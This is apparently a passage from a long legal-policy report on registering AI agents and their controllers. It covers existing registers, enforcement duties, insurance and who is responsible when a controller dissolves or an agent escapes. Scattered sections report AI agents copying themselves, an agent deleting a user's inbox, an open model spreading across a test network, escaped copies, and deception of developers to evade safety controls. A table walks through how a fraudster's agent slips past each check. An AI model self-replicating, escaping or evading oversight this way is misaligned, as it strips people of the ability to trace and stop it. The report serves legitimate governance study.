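The A-corp paper opens with a scene in which an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, making eighteen in all. A register could give a number to the model, to the deployment (one system put to a particular use), to each running copy, or to the company behind them.

| What gets the number | Entries for the eighteen copies | What a victim learns | What stays unknown |
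|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One, shared with every other user of the model | The developer | Who was using it |
| Deployment | One | Who put the agent to use, and for what | Which copy acted |
| Running copy | Eighteen | Which copy acted and, through links, which agent started it | The user, unless someone keeps account records |
| Company | One, however many agents it has | Whom to sue | Which of its agents acted |

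Chan and colleagues choose the running copy, which they call an instance. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one user's chat session. This choice makes sense because two copies of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. But the number of instances grows quickly. If each of the eighteen copies started seventeen more, there would be 324, and another round would make 5,832. Even asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance under this scheme. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds or for 20 years. No clerk could process such entries, so software would have to create them.

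Giving each copy of an AI system its own ID is useful when the register also records the links between copies. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to run a telephone fraud. The agent starts sub-agents with several AI companies, and the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the first agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, only more slowly. The links are also easy to avoid, because a user can copy the text of one session into a new one, and the company running the second session may see no connection between them.

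Registering companies avoids the need to count copies of an AI, because one entry is enough to find someone to sue. Arbel and colleagues also want penalties that influence the AI itself. Rajagopalan, quoted by Pearson, disagrees. She says that AI can act intelligently, "but only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". If she is right, knowing which copy acted matters only if it helps someone find the human responsible or stop the copy.

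Copying also gives people a way to escape a bad record. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, call this identity shedding. An agent reappears under a new identity, keeping its money and everything it has learned but leaving its debts and penalties with the old one. They compare this to the use of shell companies, and propose credentials that nobody can transfer. Such credentials would stop D from selling a well-behaved agent's reputation to someone else, but D could still start again with a fresh credential unless the register connected both credentials to D.

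The deployment seems to be the best thing to register for finding a controller. An entry for "D's purchasing agent" leads to the company that put the agent to use, and stays the same whether the agent has one running copy or 5,832. D or its provider can log a serial number for each copy under that entry. China may be heading in a similar direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that a Chinese standards committee is developing separate identifiers for an agent's software package and for each running instance, although the package would be C's product, not D's use of it.

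This would not have solved the whole mystery in the A-corp paper. The seventeen copies would share the homeowner's entry, and the other companies' agents they consulted would have their own entries. But the agent that approved the illegal connection gave a build number that nobody recognised, and it might have had no entry.

### What existing registers record

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Annex VIII requires the provider to enter its name and contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, and whether the system is still on the market. Public bodies that use such a system must also register, but private deployers need not. If a private company bought a hiring tool from C, the database would identify C but not the company using the tool. Only officials can see the entries for policing, migration and border control. The database contains little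 so far because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027. Even after that date, it would not include D's purchasing agent, which is not high-risk.

China has more experience, and Hadfield notes that it has registers for both algorithms and chatbots. Its rules on recommendation algorithms have been in force since March 2022. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment, and must display the filing number. The provider has ten working days to report a change, and twenty to cancel the filing after closing the service.

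In a 2026 guide, China's internet regulator calls for a broader, central platform where people could look up each agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. The list does not include the company using the agent, so a supplier who looked up D's agent might find only C.

When Hadfield wrote, the United States had no register specifically for AI. New York's RAISE Act changes this for a few companies by requiring large frontier developers to file disclosure statements. These resemble her register of models more than her register of agents. An investigator might use them to find A, if A were large enough, but never D. The proposed federal AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's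 *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

Private companies have moved faster. In April the credit-reporting company Experian launched a registry that links an agent to a consumer with a verified identity, issues a token for each transaction and keeps scoring the agent's behaviour, according to theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*. But Hadfield points out that private schemes can manage only the legal relationships of their members. A non-member harmed by an agent may have no right to learn whose it is.

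| Register | Named by law | Outsiders can find it | Can stop the system | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | The provider, and public bodies that use the system | Yes, except for the restricted uses and private deployers | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| China's algorithm filings | The provider of the service | Yes, through the filing number | Not a condition of filing | Not a condition of filing |
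| New York's disclosure statement | The large frontier developer | Yes, at least for the state | Only if the developer has kept the weights to itself | Probably, since its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Experian's registry | Nobody, because it is a private scheme | Businesses in the scheme can | Businesses can refuse the agent, but it keeps running | Depends on the consumer |

None of these schemes makes the controller name someone who can switch the system off at three in the morning. A register designed around the four conditions would need roughly these fields:

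- the controller's legal name and an address for legal papers;
- the agent's identifier, its public key and the limits of its authority;
- a contact who can stop the agent at any hour, and the date when someone last tested the off switch;
- the host, in case the contact does not answer;
- the insurer or other source of money for damages;
- the date when the entry lapses unless the controller renews it.

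The third and fourth fields are unusual. If D went bankrupt while its agent was still running, the supplier would learn little from D's name, but an official who could look up the host would know to call E. These details should probably be visible only to officials, since a competitor or blackmailer could misuse them.

### Privacy, cost and entries nobody updates

Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user, even if the agent's identifier doesn't contain the user's name. Businesses could also use the identifier to track an agent across websites, as they track people with cookies, and an assistant that somebody had used for years would reveal a great deal about them. A thief could steal the database that connects agents to people, or an oppressive government could demand it.

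Pairwise identifiers make this kind of tracking harder. Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that a neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release some or all of it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm. This protects people from curious businesses, but less well from a thief, who would need to break into only one place, or from a government that controls the courts.

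Collecting fewer names is safer. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, and think IDs are most useful where an agent makes large payments or contacts humans. They would still let agents without an ID use services, though perhaps at a limited rate. Narrow requirements also reduce the burden on people, because a website that demands ID from agents may have to make its human visitors prove that they are not agents.

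Cost is a weaker objection to the register of models. Hadfield argues that a developer should know what it has built and which tests it has run, so most of the work of disclosure is good practice anyway. For agents, Chan and colleagues mention Let's Encrypt, a service that automatically issues security certificates to websites. A similar service could issue IDs to people who run agents on their own machines.

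A company may find it harder to discover which agents it has. *Law at the Speed of AI* claims that most organisations now have AI agents in use without official approval, and that their directors often don't know about them. D can't register an agent that an employee set up without telling anyone. This is a reason to require an ID before an agent can get something valuable, such as a bank account or rented AI chips, because the employee must then either register the agent or do without.

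Entries also go out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated its original system card, according to Chan and colleagues. They stress that a genuine ID can still be wrong. The signature shows who wrote the entry, but the author may have made a mistake or not updated it for years. In a register of controllers, the worst case is an entry that names a company that no longer exists. If D dissolved in March and nobody cancelled its entry, a supplier deceived in August would obtain a court order, receive D's name and have nobody to sue.

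Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits, but an expiry date would cost less. If entries lasted 90 days, D's would lapse by the end of June, and after that the agent's orders would fail the seller's check. A human would have to renew the entry, because an agent that could renew its own registration might keep a defunct company's credential valid indefinitely.

### Could engineers manage without new law?

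Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think that existing law and better engineering can deal with most of these problems. They see AI agents as software, which lawmakers should not try to discipline like human employees. They treat the law on human agents as a list of things that can go wrong, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and look for technical ways to prevent each one.

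One of Desai and Riedl's main answers is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. The business that runs the interface decides which requests to accept. For example, a lemon supplier's interface could reject any order more than ten times a customer's usual size. D's agent, which normally orders 200 crates, then could not order 200,000, even if it decided to. Desai and Riedl also propose training agents to observe something like a human agent's duty of loyalty, and having them explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

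Where this works, it is better than a register. Refusing a mistaken order costs less than suing over it, and the supplier doesn't need to know who sent the order. Some people who favour identifiers also think little new law is necessary. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu say their scheme could start with existing and proposed technical standards, without legislation. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate responsibility for agents that make payments, though GLEIF has an interest in how businesses identify those agents.

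But an interface mainly protects the business that runs it. In one of Desai and Riedl's own examples, a person hostile to the US government has an agent write 200,000 false posts about two politicians and make them appear to come from many different people. A social network could limit the number of posts, and a well-trained model could refuse to write them. But if the person used a model without that training and spread the posts across several networks, investigators would still need that person's name.

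Kolt (2026) partly agrees with the engineers. He thinks the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might fail with AI agents because they act so fast and their decisions are so hard to interpret. But he concludes that society needs new legal infrastructure as well as new technology, including ways to make agents visible. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the permission. For example, an agent might still have a working password from an employee whom D dismissed in January.

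Engineers could build the keys, the spending limits and the links between copies without new legislation. But only the law can make D legally responsible for its agent, or require an unwilling registry to give the supplier D's name.

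## How can registration be enforced against those who avoid it?

A court can order a registry to disclose D's name only if D registered its agent. D has good reasons to register, since it wants suppliers to trust it and its address is already public, but someone who uses an agent for fraud has equally good reasons not to. A register therefore tends to list mainly people whom victims could have found without it.

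Suppose a fraudster runs an agent that poses as a fruit wholesaler and collects deposits from restaurants and shops for lemons that don't exist. The law can't make her register the agent if she has decided not to. It can only change whether other people are willing to trade with an unregistered agent, rent it a computer or pay it.

### Can benefits attract people to the register?

Werbach thinks the law can attract people to register instead of forcing them. His standard level of registration offers limited liability, which a court could take away from someone who abused it. Insurers could also learn from the records what they were covering, so a market in AI insurance could develop. Insurance would presumably make registration more attractive, and more registrations would give insurers more information. He expects this cycle to sustain itself without a government mandate.

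The offer would probably appeal to D, which has assets to protect. It is worthless to the fraudster, who can't be found and so already pays nothing.

Arbel and colleagues agree that a working register would create some demand by itself. In a large deal, for example, a business may refuse to trade with an agent that seems unable to pay damages. But they give four reasons why voluntary registration would fall short:

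- **Strangers.** A person can insist on a credential only before a deal. Someone whose house is damaged by an AI-operated drone, or whose face appears in a deepfake, never had the chance.
- **False credentials.** A careful business will detect a forged credential, but other people will believe it, just as they believe phishing emails.
- **Complicit partners.** Money launderers and buyers of illegal goods prefer to deal with someone anonymous.
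- **Wilful blindness.** Checking costs money, delays sales and turns some customers away. A business that never asks can also say that it never knew.

They conclude that the law should eventually require registration for agents that act in public. A legal duty directly addresses wilful blindness, and penalties can discourage forgery. The duty does less for strangers, because the owner of the damaged house still has no credential to inspect. It helps that owner only if the agent had to register for some other reason, such as to rent the computer it runs on.

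### A duty on business partners to check

Hadfield would penalize commercial buyers of AI models that fail to check that a model is registered, just as American employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Those who deal with an AI agent would also have to check its registration. The government would then need fewer inspectors, because thousands of businesses would refuse unregistered systems in the course of their ordinary work.

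Under a proposal by Arbel and colleagues, a business that fails to check an agent's registration would share liability for the harm the agent causes. If an online marketplace let the fraudster's agent sell lemons without a credential, the restaurants could recover their deposits from the marketplace. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and activities such as driving, where accidents involving strangers are inevitable. Software could do much of the checking. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a regulator could make the programs that supervise a company's agents refuse messages from any agent without a valid registration.

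The businesses that must check registration bear the cost. Suppose the marketplace would spend $2,000 a year on checks and lose another $5,000 in profit from agents it turned away. If inspectors catch one in fifty offenders each year, the penalty must exceed $350,000 for checking to be cheaper. If they catch one in five, the threshold falls to $35,000. Shared liability helps because victims then do some of the inspecting.

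A fraudster can get round the duty by finding a trading partner who does not check credentials or, more easily, by using an agent that can pass for a human. Arbel and colleagues would place no new burden on humans who buy and sell for themselves, so an agent that signs its emails with a human name may never have to show a credential. Closing that gap would mean asking everyone for identification, including those humans.

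### Revocation

Once partners have to check that an agent is registered, the government can exclude the agent by cancelling its registration. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". If buyers' software checked a model's registration every time it sent the model a request, suspending the registration would quickly halt the model's use across the country. Losing registration would take away most of an agent's economic value, so its owner would have a reason to keep it within the law.

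The term slightly overstates what revocation does. Revocation does not stop the agent from running, just as suspending a car's authorisation does not stop the car. The agent would keep running unless its host also had to check the register and shut down any system whose entry had lapsed. If E checked every hour, it would shut down D's agent within an hour of revocation.

Much of the harm from suspending a model falls on innocent users. If 5,000 companies have built products on A's model, suspending it stops the products of all 5,000, including companies that never caused any trouble. The register must also be very reliable, because if it failed, businesses would have to either refuse every agent or accept them all.

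Someone who has lost a registration can try to return under a new company's name, or look for partners who check registrations only once. The fraudster does not need to do either, because she never had a registration.

### Companies that rent out computing power

Every AI agent needs a computer to run on, even an agent that harms only people it does no business with. A know-your-customer duty for hosting providers could therefore identify operators whom no trading partner would check.

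In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed such a duty. According to *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, American cloud providers would have had to verify their customers' identities and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The rule would also have let the government ban or restrict particular foreign customers, or customers from particular countries. Although the rule was aimed at foreign customers, a provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them.

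The Department of Commerce's know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Two months earlier, the Trump administration had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which the proposal was partly meant to carry out.

A much narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns companies in China and other restricted countries that rent advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere. A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote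 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The fraudster doesn't work for a restricted company, and if she rents eight of those chips, she uses about 1% of the threshold. The rule therefore doesn't require E to find out who she is.

Requiring hosts to check every customer's identity would cost them money, which they would pass on to customers, and thieves might steal the identity documents they collect. To evade the rule, someone would need a false identity, a person willing to rent the machines for them, a host that ignores the rule, or their own computer.

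### Payments

An agent that makes money needs somewhere to receive it. Hadfield and colleagues consider limiting the kinds of payments agents can make, requiring checks before an agent can make any transaction, and setting up procedures to freeze accounts connected to rogue agents. Banks would bear most of the direct cost. Honest businesses would also be harmed when a bank froze their accounts by mistake.

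The obvious way around limits on ordinary payments is cryptocurrency, which anyone can obtain without showing identification and nobody can take back once it is spent. Hadfield and colleagues warn that tight limits could drive agents towards it. They think extending know-your-customer rules across the economy would be onerous and hard to do uniformly, and would rather start with AI companies training their agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That should discourage agents from using cryptocurrency unprompted, but a fraudster would tell her agent to use it.

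Few restaurants would pay the lemon seller in cryptocurrency, so she would probably do better to borrow somebody else's bank account. An agent that steals cryptocurrency directly does not have this problem, so payment controls will catch some crimes much more often than others.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A surety bond is a promise by a third party, usually a financial company, to pay up to a fixed sum if the person who bought the bond fails to pay. Werbach requires one for his highest level of registration. A bond guarantees some money even if the operator goes bankrupt, but the sum can be far too small. A $100,000 bond would cover many lost deposits on lemons but only 0.5% of the $20 million of spoiled food in the warehouse example.

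Insurance can cover more, and insurers may also improve behaviour. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that when this works well, companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and those practices gradually become industry standards. Insurers would then do some of the supervision that regulators have no time for.

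The insurance market is currently moving the other way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced and falls under policies written for other risks, while more and more policies exclude it. Agents' abilities also seem to be growing faster than their reliability. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li mentions an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Li thinks such risks are difficult to price because records are thin and agents' behaviour varies from one run to the next.

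This is a problem for Werbach's cycle, which needs insurers to take part. Registration could give them better records, but an insurer cannot learn from an entry identifying D how often D's agent makes expensive mistakes. Compulsory insurance would also be risky at the moment, because D could not lawfully run its agent if no insurer would sell the required policy.

D pays its own premium, while the fraudster can operate uninsured as long as her host and partners never ask for proof of insurance. Her victims might still receive something from a guarantee fund, which *Acting with AI* lists among scholars' proposals. If a levy on premiums financed the fund, honest operators would be paying for dishonest ones, as insured drivers do for uninsured ones. *Acting with AI* adds that insurance determines who pays without settling who is responsible, and that insured operators may become careless unless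 their liability depends on how well they checked the agent's limits.

### What happened to two real registers

The United States has required owners to register most drones since 2015. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in May 2017, but Congress restored it that December. Owners must put their registration number on the drone. Since nobody on the ground can read a number on a flying drone, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later added Remote ID, which it has fully enforced since March 2024. Most registered drones must now broadcast an identifying number, their own position and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the broadcast, but only officials can match the number to a name.

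The FAA also made manufacturers build Remote ID into most new models, so ordinary buyers have little to do to comply. Someone who wants to hide can disable the transmitter or build a drone from parts. A drone that broadcasts nothing attracts suspicion, but only if someone is checking for a signal. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the police forces it spoke to knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA was working on a system to let police look up owners, but had no timetable for it.

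The number of registered drones is weak evidence of compliance, because nobody has counted the drones whose owners never registered. A register of AI agents would have the same problem, and agents are much harder to detect than drones.

The second register was supposed to reveal who owns companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small American companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to report in the first year. Anyone who deliberately failed to report risked a fine of $500 a day and up to two years in prison. Most large companies were exempt because other regulators already knew who they were.

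Business groups sued over the burden. In December 2024 a federal court in Texas suspended the reporting duty nationwide, and the deadline moved several times during the appeals. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against American citizens or domestic companies. Later that month it exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name their American owners.

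The exemption left out nearly all the companies that the register was meant to cover. It also made evasion easy, since an American who wanted to own a company secretly only had to form it in the United States. If the fraudster set up an American company to rent computers, an honest host could learn the company's name and still not find the fraudster's name in a federal register.

The drone rule requires very little of ordinary owners and puts much of the work on manufacturers. The ownership rule required millions of small businesses to file a new form, with serious penalties and no obvious benefit to them. A register of AI agents would probably last longer if it followed the drone rule. For example, C could build registration into its product so that D's agent registered in D's name when D first switched it on. Users would then comply without taking any extra steps, and anyone who wanted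 to avoid registration would have to alter the software.

### One unregistered agent, followed twice

Suppose a legislature has adopted every duty described above, and the fraudster starts selling her imaginary lemons. She first runs the agent on rented computers and later moves it to a machine in her spare room.

| Check | On rented computers | On her own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Host verifies its customer | Fails if she uses a stolen identity or a host abroad | There is no host |
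| Buyers check the agent's registration | Fails if the agent passes for a human | Fails for the same reason |
| Bank verifies the account holder | Fails if somebody lends her an account | Fails for the same reason |
| Insurer or bond company examines the risk | Fails if nobody asks for proof of cover | Fails for the same reason |
| Government revokes the registration | There is nothing to revoke | There is nothing to revoke |

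She can get past every check, but each one requires an extra step that leaves traces. To use rented computers, she needs a stolen identity, a borrowed bank account and a convincing human persona. When the restaurants complain, the police can follow the deposits to the account and the emails to the host. The host may have only a false name, but it can shut down the machine that afternoon and hand over its records.

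If she runs the agent at home, only the bank still requires proof of identity. Her internet provider knows where she lives, but it sees only encrypted traffic and has no reason to think an AI agent is producing it. If she hides her network address, the borrowed account may be the only lead the police have. Until someone finds the machine, only she can stop the agent. But she has to buy the hardware, and a model small enough to run on it will probably be less capable than the models she could rent.

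### Open-weight models

She can do the second run only because she can download a model. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse requests without a credential. That developer can also train the model to show a credential when dealing with others, but Arbel and colleagues note that not every developer would do this and that users can undo the training. Someone has already published a version of one of OpenAI's open-weight models with most of its safeguards removed.

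Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check the model's registration. When she wrote, open models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below her threshold, but she expected that smaller models might need regulation as they improved. There is now some evidence for this. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines of a small network in four out of five attempts, though the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Models that spread this way could not be switched off from a central point, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

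*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that even an unregistered agent depends on others. When it tries to buy computing power, sell its work or obtain data, businesses that check registrations will turn it away. The more businesses check, the less the agent can get. The paper therefore proposes making registration a condition of deployment before many unregistered agents are in use. It accepts that its scheme cannot stop a model from running on a device the model has already taken over. The scheme also relies on protocols from the company Nooriam, which would benefit if governments adopted the scheme.

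The reply is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect may be small until nearly all hosts check, because the agent needs only one that doesn't. If 90% of hosts check and the agent approaches ten at random, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If 99% check, it has to approach a hundred for roughly the same chance. Approaching a hundred hosts would discourage a human, but software can write to them all in a few minutes.

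### Foreign countries

The fraudster could also rent computers in a country that has no register. Hadfield answers that a duty on buyers would reach foreign sellers, because American customers could lawfully buy from a foreign developer only if it had registered. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise one another's registrations if these meet minimum standards, much as they already recognise foreign companies. They admit that an agreement would be slow to reach, but expect that if a few large economies started without waiting for one, others would have good reason to follow.

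Both replies depend on the foreign company wanting lawful access to a large market. A software company in Singapore wants that, but a hosting company that specialises in customers who want to stay anonymous does not.

The American chip rule puts stronger pressure on foreign data centres because they need the chips it controls. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not provide information from its customer checks, the government presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use. A cautious supplier will then refuse to sell without a licence. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has to find out who its customers are, even if its own country does not require it to.

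Investigating customers is expensive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to learn about their customers' customers, and that their existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. This work is easier to justify for 750 chips than for eight. If the United States lowered the threshold enough to cover the fraudster, small hosts worldwide would have to investigate their customers, and she could still use older chips, chips from another country or the computer in her spare room.

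## Who takes over when the controller disappears or loses control?

A controller who registers every agent honestly may still die, go bankrupt, abandon an agent or lose track of a copy. Current law has detailed rules about who then gets the controller's property, but very few about who must stop the agent.

### The controller dies or dissolves

When somebody dies in England, an executor or administrator collects their property, pays their debts and passes on what remains. If the dead person ran an agent on a laptop, the executor gets the laptop and the copy of the model on it. The bank pays the balance of any account to the estate. Cryptocurrency belongs to the estate too, but the executor can't spend it without the private key. The executor has no specific duty to look for running software, so an agent on a rented server could keep running until payments from the dead person's card stopped.

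When a company goes bankrupt, a liquidator sells its property and can disclaim, or give up, anything that nobody will buy or that may oblige the company to pay money. A liquidator could therefore disclaim an AI agent that keeps running up debts. A licensing scheme might not prevent this, because in *Re Celtic Extraction* (1999) the Court of Appeal let liquidators disclaim waste management licences, along with the duties attached to them. American law is stricter. In *Midlantic* (1986), a case about a bankrupt company's contaminated waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law that protects the public from identified hazards. For that rule to apply to AI agents, a legislature would first have to pass such a law for them.

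A company ceases to exist when it is dissolved, often without a liquidator. *Buzzlines Coaches* (2021), a note by the law firm Ashfords, explains that directors can apply to have their company struck off the register, and that the registrar can strike it off for failing to file documents. When the registrar does this, perhaps nobody has gone through the company's assets. Ashfords mentions overlooked bank balances and trademarks, and an AI agent would be just as easy to miss.

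Under the *Companies Act 2006*, whatever a British company still owns when it dissolves passes to the Crown, meaning the state. The Crown takes the company's property and rights "but not its liabilities", according to a summary of official guidelines in ACCA's *Bona vacantia*. So if D dissolves on 1 March, the Crown immediately owns D's bank balance, its computers and its rights under the hosting contract with E. For the weights, the Crown may get only whatever copyright or licence D had, because English courts have generally refused to treat pure information as property.

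The Crown can also refuse the property. The Treasury Solicitor, a government lawyer, has three years to disclaim it after learning that the Crown may own it, or normally twelve months if an interested person asks for a decision. The law then treats the property as if the Crown had never owned it. The disclaimer ends the dissolved company's rights and liabilities in the property but generally leaves everyone else's unchanged. A court can transfer the property to someone who claims an interest in it or is still liable because of it. The Treasury Solicitor regularly disclaims land. In the High Court case *Robert Lulham & Anor v The Crown State Commissioners*, for example, the Treasury Solicitor had disclaimed a dissolved company's freehold in March 2022.

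These periods suit land much better than software. E's contract with D runs out in December, so the agent would probably stop long before the Crown had to decide whether to keep it. In the meantime, the Crown would own some of what the agent depends on, but would have no specific duty to switch the agent off. If E's servers were abroad, even the Crown's ownership of them might be uncertain. The Isle of Man Government's *Property of Dissolved Companies* warns that the state's claim to a dissolved company's foreign assets depends on the law where those assets are located.

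### The controller walks away

Suppose someone pays for a year of hosting, starts an agent and throws away the password. She is still alive and still owns the bank account, so a victim who finds her can sue. A court might well find her careless for starting an agent she could not stop. English law is unsettled on whether people can give up ownership of a thing just by abandoning it, but abandonment does not cancel claims for harm they have already caused.

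If a company abandons an agent and stops filing its accounts, the registrar will eventually strike the company off. The company is then dissolved, and whatever it owned goes to the Crown. Whether the company has only abandoned the agent or has also been dissolved, the agent keeps running until the host switches it off or the payments end.

### A copy escapes

If a copy of an agent runs on a stranger's computer, the original owner keeps whatever rights it had in the weights. The owner may be able to sue a thief, and it can ask the stranger's hosting provider to delete the copy. The law has not settled who owns money the copy has earned. Existing AI rules mostly require the developer to report what happened.

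California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a frontier model or having its weights stolen counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which no injuries have been reported, would not qualify on either ground. It might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

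Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, promise to report some serious incidents even if nobody is injured. They must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying its own weights to another computer. The deadline is two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The code is voluntary, though signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act.

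Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. In the Hugging Face case, the code's five days would have started only when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, nine days after the attack began. Neither text requires anyone to take over an escaped copy.

### Could whoever finds the system keep it?

Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that two old property rules can assign an owner to most autonomous AI. Accession gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected to it, so a calf belongs to the cow's owner. First possession gives an unowned thing to whoever takes control of it first, as when a hunter catches a wild elk.

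Fagan would use accession when somebody can trace the AI to its maker. In his example, a company, Parent, builds an agent to look for gaps between patents and tells it to make a profit. The agent secretly creates a second business that sells medical software based on its discoveries. Fagan thinks Parent should own that business too, because Parent would invest less in such agents if it could lose what they produced. A strict liability rule could also make Parent responsible for any harm.

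If nobody can trace the AI, Fagan would assign it based on where it runs. An AI on a private server that only one company uses would go to that company, much as beavers may belong to the owner of the land where they build their lodge. An AI on a large cloud platform is more like an animal roaming free. A platform owner such as Amazon did nothing to attract the AI and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it, so Fagan would give it to the first person who gains decrypted access.

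A finder who became the owner would receive the agent's future earnings, but would also owe tax and be liable for what the agent does next. Fagan is particularly concerned about tax, because an agent with no traceable owner could avoid it and undercut competitors who pay. Some agents would not be worth capturing on these terms, so he suggests that governments or charities offer bounties for them. He would not make the state the owner by default, because the state would have no control until someone secured the agent, and state ownership would give rivals less reason to try.

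Fagan acknowledges that American hacking law and cloud contracts currently prohibit a finder from breaking in to take control of an AI, and he would change them. If an AI is untraceable because its maker has dissolved, he also treats it as free for anyone to take. In Britain, though, such an AI might belong to the Crown.

Permission to capture ownerless agents would also give hackers an excuse. Someone who broke into D's agent while D was still in business could claim they thought it had no owner. A legislature would need to require at least a search of the register, a notice and a waiting period. Bounties are also easy to abuse. Someone could hand in one copy, collect the money and leave ten others running, or create agents just to turn them in.

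### The last keeper of an animal

English law avoids a gap in liability for animals by leaving the old keeper responsible until there is a new one. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, a keeper is anyone who owns an animal or has it in their possession. Keepers are strictly liable for damage by dangerous species, and in some circumstances for damage by other animals. If an animal no longer has an owner or possessor, section 6(3) provides that its last keeper "continues to be a keeper of the animal until another person becomes a keeper".

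A farmer who opens the gate and drives away is therefore still the bull's keeper. Scotland's version, *Meaning of a keeper of an animal*, in a 1987 Act, expressly covers abandonment and escape, and provides that the Crown does not become the owner of an abandoned animal. The *Interpretation* section of the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 applies the last-keeper rule to licensing.

The *Animals Act 1971* also provides that someone who takes in a stray to prevent damage, or to return it to its owner, does not become its keeper just by doing so. If a horse is on land in England without permission, the occupier may detain it but must tell the police within 24 hours. If nobody entitled to the horse claims it and pays for any damage within 96 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays, the occupier becomes its owner and may sell it or have it destroyed.

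Having an animal on your land does not by itself make you its keeper. DWF's *Bull v Helps* (2024), a law firm's case report, describes a woman whose horse kicked her in the face in someone else's paddock. The court struck out her claim under the Act against the paddock's owners because they were not the horse's keepers.

Under a similar rule for AI, an agent's last controller would remain its controller until somebody else took over. E, like the owners of the paddock, could stop the agent to prevent damage without becoming its controller. After a short notice period, E could delete the agent or let another company adopt it. The rule would work well for the woman who threw away her password.

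The comparison is weaker when an agent makes copies. A bull is in only one place, so it makes sense for one person's responsibility to end when another takes possession of it. If somebody takes over one copy of an agent, the others may still be running, and the last controller should remain responsible for those, which would require an explicit provision in the statute.

A company that no longer exists cannot remain a keeper. On a literal reading, a dissolved company's bull would belong to the Crown, which would become its keeper. If the Crown disclaimed the bull, the dissolved company would again be the last keeper, and a victim would have nobody to sue. A rule that holds the last controller responsible therefore needs money set aside to compensate victims after the controller is gone.

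### Radioactive sources with nobody in charge

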